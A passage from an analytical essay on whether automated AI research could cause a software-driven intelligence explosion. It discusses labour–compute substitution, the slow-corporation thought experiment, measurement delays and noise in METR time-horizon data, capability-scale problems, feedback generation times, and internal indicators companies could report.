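The strongest argument against the sceptics' model is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments then both grow with A. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, F also grows in proportion to A, so the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. The model's prediction that progress must stall when σ is below 1 therefore depends on the assumption that the compute needed per experiment never falls.

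But the computing power needed for a given experiment has been falling for years, so this can't explain why acceleration would begin only after full automation. The argument also fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because companies use better algorithms to train more ambitious models rather than to train similar ones with less computing power. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This counts strongly against a σ near zero, but less strongly against values like 0.7, since growing research staffs could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

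Researchers could also learn from small training runs and extrapolate. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some algorithmic advances also improve models at low levels of compute.

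However, the compute behind the more demanding innovations in Barnett's list grew about 2.5-fold a year. He counts raw operations, so this growth came on top of any savings from better algorithms. If the need for compute rises with progress rather than with time, compressing five years of progress into one would require about 100 times as much compute per innovation by the end of that year. Part of the growth probably occurred because researchers use whatever compute they have. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the original papers, so his figures omit failed attempts and often the large runs that confirm a method still works at scale.

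Small runs also can't reveal abilities that small models lack. In the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), one participant doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced reasoning models. Those models weren't capable enough for reasoning training to show results. This example matters because reasoning models are the most obvious cause of the speed-up in 2024.

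Some algorithms may also improve capability only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They note that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected more compute every year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that help without larger training runs.

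Better choice of experiments is more likely to matter after full automation than before it. If AI picks experiments that are ten times as informative, a company gains as much as it would from ten times the experimental compute, and any ceiling on its progress rises tenfold. People still make most of these choices, so a flat trend now doesn't rule out fast progress later. But the trend would then be flat mainly because of AI's weak judgement, and the shortage of chips would matter mostly because people use them inefficiently.

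Forethought also expects companies to reorganise research around abundant labour. Economic studies find that labour replaces capital more easily over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because businesses need time to find methods that suit the new mix. Fast-thinking AI researchers might find such methods in days or weeks. This too could hold only after full automation, since people still have to redesign the work today. It is speculative, though, because some new methods would need large experiments to test.

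### The slow-corporation thought experiment

*Slow corporations* asks what would happen to a company with much less research labour but the same computing power. It compares three imaginary companies and measures their computing power in H100s, a type of AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
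| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, when its researchers think 50 times as fast and so do 50 years of work in one. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp's labour advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is about 20 times.

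Many people accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless but doubt that AutomatedCorp would be very fast, and those views can be consistent. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, cutting labour to a hundredth reduces output to 2% of normal, while raising it a hundredfold only doubles output. Similarly, a wheat farmer would be ruined by having a hundredth of the usual water but would gain little from having a hundred times as much.

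The post replies that today's mix of labour and compute isn't special. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless, so it would be an odd coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at just the speed and ability of today's researchers. Sceptics can answer that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown nearly as much, so the past growth isn't a test of the limit they have in mind.

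Another objection, from a commenter, is that SlowCorp does badly partly because nobody has developed methods for a company with 625,000 chips per researcher. If AI research had always had few, slow researchers and plentiful chips, it would have automated far more of its experiments, and SlowCorp would do better. The tenfold gap therefore probably overstates how much labour matters.

Even if the thought experiment is right, it doesn't help to explain the flat trend. With the post's allowance for people getting in each other's way, SlowCorp's effective labour is about 150 times smaller, ignoring differences in staff quality. A tenfold slowdown implies an exponent on labour of about 0.46. At that value, doubling research labour today would make software progress 37% faster. Accepting the case for AutomatedCorp therefore gives one less reason to attribute the missing acceleration to a shortage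 of chips.

Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute limits, software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. An increase that large would otherwise take about 4.4 years if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Epoch AI calls a software-driven explosion unlikely, which overlaps with Forethought's estimate.

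They would be further apart if anyone could measure σ. If the weights are equal and algorithms supply 42% of progress, a thousandfold rise in labour would compress a year of progress into about five months at a σ of 0.7, about ten weeks at 0.83 and less than four weeks at 1. These figures don't allow for research getting harder. Whitfill and Wu's data don't show which of these values of σ is correct.

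## Delay and noise between faster research and visible progress

Faster research takes time to produce better public models, and test scores are noisy, so AI agents could have been speeding up research since the summer of 2026 without outsiders seeing it yet. Anyone who gives this reply can accept that automation has a gradual effect and reject only the fourth premise, that observers would notice. How long the reply remains plausible depends on the length of the delay and the size of the speed-up. Some of the delays would also slow a takeoff.

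### From an idea to a public score

Suppose an AI agent finds a better mix of training text in June 2026. The company first tries it on small models, which can be quick. The two Anthropic researchers working on the weak-supervision problem, for example, had their result in about a week. If the change affects pretraining, it then has to wait for the next big run, which Chan and colleagues note needs months of planning and reserved hardware. The run itself can take three months or more, and post-training, safety checks and the release follow.

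Independent testing adds more delay. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but broken tasks and checks for cheating extend this to at least one or two weeks. Publication can take much longer. In October 2026, METR's page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

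Improvements to post-training are faster because the company can apply them to a model it already has. The table compares the two routes.

| Stage | Change to post-training | Change to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1 week | 2 months |
| Waiting for a training run | None | 3 months |
| Training | 1 month | 3 months |
| Final checks and release | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| Independent testing and publication | 2 weeks | 2 months |
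| Total | Under 3 months | About a year |

Several of these figures are guesses, since companies rarely publish them. The 2.5 months for release is the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). An improvement that just misses one release could wait that long for the next.

If heavy use of agents began in June 2026, the first resulting post-training gains should have reached public scores around September. Most pretraining gains should arrive by summer 2027. Some may come sooner, since OpenAI's staff already credit Codex with key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. But the scores available in December 2026 mostly reflect research from before agents did much of the work.

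### How many models it takes to see a change

Even after the better models are released, a small speed-up is hard to see. Modest automation is predicted to shorten the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 6.5, which over a year raises the final time horizon by a factor of only about 1.1. A fourfold gain in research labour is predicted to shorten the doubling time to 5.3 months, which raises the final horizon by a factor of about 1.45.

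The error in a single measurement is larger than either. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Later that month, METR (2026) reported that a new set of tasks had lowered the upper limit for the same model from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. That correction alone could hide a year's worth of the smaller speed-up.

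Averaging over many models reduces the error. In the year to May 2026, METR added 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to its page, not counting gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. If models arrive at a steady rate, the time T until a speed-up is twice as large as its standard error is given by

T³ = 12 s² / (m d²)

Here s is the error in a single measurement, in doublings; m is the number of models per month; and d is the rise in the number of doublings per month. An upper limit of 2.3 times the estimate implies a standard error of about a factor of 1.5, or 0.61 doublings.

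| Speed-up | Wait if the doubling time was 7 months | Wait if it was 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 35 months | 24 months |
| 31% | 13 months | 9 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 4 months |

At the end of each wait, observers have only an even chance of finding a statistically significant change. The calculation also assumes that they know the old trend exactly and can use all 13 models. METR fits its trend only to models that were the best of their time, and if half of the 13 qualify, the waits grow by about a quarter. However, some errors affect all models alike and shift the whole line without changing its slope, which would make a speed-up easier to see.

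Uncertainty about the existing trend is another problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Progress is 38% faster at the fast end of that range than at the slow end, which is a bigger difference than a fourfold gain in labour would make under the less favourable assumptions.

METR's experience suggests that detection can take longer than the formula implies. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein recalls that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of four months. METR then added older models, and the paper of March 2025 reported seven months. In September 2025, Rein still had very low confidence in the faster trend and called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines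 to 10 or 15 points. METR's estimates became much faster only with the January 2026 update, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR therefore took 13 months to go from a first hint to a firm estimate of a change that made progress about 75% faster, while the formula gives seven months for a change of that size.

Adding the delay before publication to the waits for a four-month doubling time gives a rough timetable. If agents doubled the pace of research in June 2026, the change should become visible between the end of 2026 and the autumn of 2027. A 31% speed-up should become visible between the late spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028, and a 7% speed-up no earlier than the second half of 2028. So delay and noise easily explain why a modest speed-up would have no visible effect today, but they could not explain the absence of a visible effect from a doubling for much more than another year.

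### Worn-out tests and unreleased models

The best models are now hard to measure because they pass nearly every task. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until this autumn. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from a model twice as capable.

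*How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet the model's estimated horizon was just under an hour. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

Harder tests fix this, but their results are difficult to compare with older ones. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Unless METR runs enough older models on the new tasks, a bend in the trend around that date could come from the change of test rather than from AI assistance, which one would expect to start showing at about the same time. METR had a similar problem with its January update, when it did not retest any models from before 2023 and so could not compare growth rates on the old and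 new task sets over the whole period.

Companies can also hide an acceleration by holding models back. A constant delay only postpones the evidence, but a growing delay can hide a speed-up for as long as it keeps growing. Suppose a company releases models two months after finishing them, and a year later the gap has grown to five months. The public then sees nine months of the company's progress in twelve months, so progress inside the company could have become a third faster without changing the public trend. Conversely, a company that shortens its delay will seem to accelerate.

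The scores of unreleased models made the recent speed-up at Anthropic clear. But even internal data is noisy. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval for the company's pace as roughly 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace, a range that includes both a modest speed-up and a dramatic one.

### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability can rank models but have no fixed unit. Better data would not solve this problem. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether ten points on the ECI are the same improvement at 130 as at 150, because the spacing depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and test scores.

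For example, suppose the best models in three successive years have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, the gains are 3 and then 12, so progress accelerates. Measured in doublings, progress is steady, because the horizon doubles twice each year. Now suppose a model with a horizon of h hours solves a share h/(h + 2) of the problems on some benchmark. The three models score 33%, 67% and 89%, so progress on the benchmark slows down.

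Lewis shows that treating every added hour of time horizon as the same amount of progress leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis also suspects that the 2024 speed-up is partly an artefact of changes in the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. METR's time horizon has a similar break where its set of very short tasks ends and longer projects begin. These changes could have bent both the ECI and the time horizon upward in 2024, in which case the two measures don't confirm each other. Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive, since the ECI may have corrected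 for the sharper tests. The analysis also matters less for progress since early 2025, when the best models were already well past the very short tasks.

The best answer to Lewis is to compare lengths of time instead of amounts of capability. In an example from Ord, people alone would produce the path A(t), and AI assistance turns it into A(10t), so each year brings a decade of progress. Changing the capability scale stretches both paths in the same way, so the factor of ten stays the same. Fast takeoff and the progress multiplier are also defined in terms of time, so they mean the same thing on every capability scale.

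However, the answer doesn't justify inferring acceleration, or its absence, from the shape of a single curve. A sceptic's argument from a straight line on the ECI depends on the choice of scale just as much as an argument for acceleration from a steep curve of time horizons. Both require a comparison with the progress that would have happened without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

A competitor that uses less AI in its research could be a rough substitute. Suppose two companies start level, and one becomes 31% faster while the other keeps its old pace. After a year, the first company has a model that the second will match 3.7 months later. To measure this lead, observers only need to rank the models, which Lewis thinks the tests allow. If the first company were twice as fast, its lead would be a year. In practice, the slower company may copy the faster one or buy more chips, and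 observers can't know how large the lead was until the slower company catches up.

Algorithmic efficiency also avoids much of the problem, because computing power has a real unit. Halving the number of operations needed to reach a fixed test score means the same thing whatever the scale of capability. Lewis accepts that such ratios are meaningful, though he notes that a tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't make a model ten times as capable. The gain can still depend on the training budget. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small budget but 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times as large.

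Lewis thinks economic measures such as revenue are the least bad, because money is closer to what people care about. But they are among the worst for detecting an acceleration early, since businesses take time to adopt new models.

### The time for each round of feedback

Delays in testing and publication hide an acceleration without slowing it down, because a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Delays in experiments and training also slow the acceleration itself, because the next round of improvement has to wait for that work to finish.

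Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He uses it to work out when growth could approach a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. Each round adds only a finite amount, so a finite number of rounds can never be enough. Infinitely many rounds have to fit in before that date, which requires the generation time to approach zero. It also has to shrink quickly enough for the total

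T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

to stay finite. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however much each round adds. The gains per round don't have to grow at all, as long as together they exceed every limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the infinite series ends after four years. Real chip factories could not keep up, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop could get arbitrarily short.

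Growth can be faster than exponential even when the generation time is fixed. If each round takes six months and adds the square of the current capability, then capability starting at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after two years. The doubling time keeps falling, but there is no asymptote because only two rounds fit into each year. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time for this reason, and warns that growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would not show that an asymptote was coming. He also says that no limited stretch of data can confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

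A fast takeoff can happen without an asymptote, but it needs either short rounds or very large gains in each. In the earlier table, a change to pretraining takes about eight months before the improved model can help with research. The remaining four or five months delay only the public evidence. If rounds take eight months, fitting four years of progress into eight months would require a single round to make progress six times as fast. No feedback from the first round could appear until that round ended. Long rounds are therefore a good explanation for the missing acceleration and also a reason to expect a slower takeoff.

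Post-training could get around this, since its rounds take little more than a month in the same table, and six of them would fit into eight months. But if the company released its models, such rapid improvement would reach the public within three months, so it can't explain a long period without visible acceleration. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff after years of flat trends has to assume that rounds are long now and will become much shorter, or that companies will keep their best models secret.

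AI could shorten the rounds to some extent. Ord discusses a proposal in which each generation of AI finds ways to train the next one faster. But automating the researchers doesn't shorten a training run by itself. If a company cuts a three-month run to one month on the same chips, it can use only a third as much computation to train the model, and better algorithms have to make up the difference.

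### Earlier signs inside the companies

AI companies could see an acceleration months before anyone else. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects, several of which would be useful here.

| Measure | What would change if AI were speeding up research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It would fall faster than before | It doesn't identify the cause |
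| Staff estimates of the speed-up | Estimates would rise, including forecasts for the next six months | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Researchers' time | More would go to directing and checking AI | Priorities can change for other reasons |
| Use of computing power | More would go to running AI agents inside the company | More efficient agents need less |
| Compute's share of research spending | It would rise | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |

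Only the first measures the pace of progress directly. A company could test its current methods on small models every month and see a gain soon after the first experiments, up to a year before it showed in public scores. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on post-training to keep the cost down, and reporting training and inference efficiency separately. Because methods can work differently at larger scales, the company would also need to check the results with an occasional large run.

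The other measures mostly track how much work AI does. They would give a better starting date for the delay estimates than June 2026, which is based on the running time of agents at a single company. Comparing the computing power a company uses for its own agents with what it uses to serve customers would help separate automation from ordinary growth. The number of researchers is a poorer guide. Automation might eventually reduce it, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable while people are still the bottleneck in the last steps, so companies could hire more researchers shortly before they stop needing them.

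Ord proposes that leading companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A fall from eight months to four would be an important warning even if benchmark scores had not changed, because feedback could then compound twice as often.

Companies have reason to keep such figures private, since how they divide their computing power is commercially sensitive. They might also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report the figures to governments confidentially, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public, and that outsiders check them. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at one company.

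Even good internal data might give little warning. Chan and colleagues note that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened. And automating the last task left to people could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured share of automated work.
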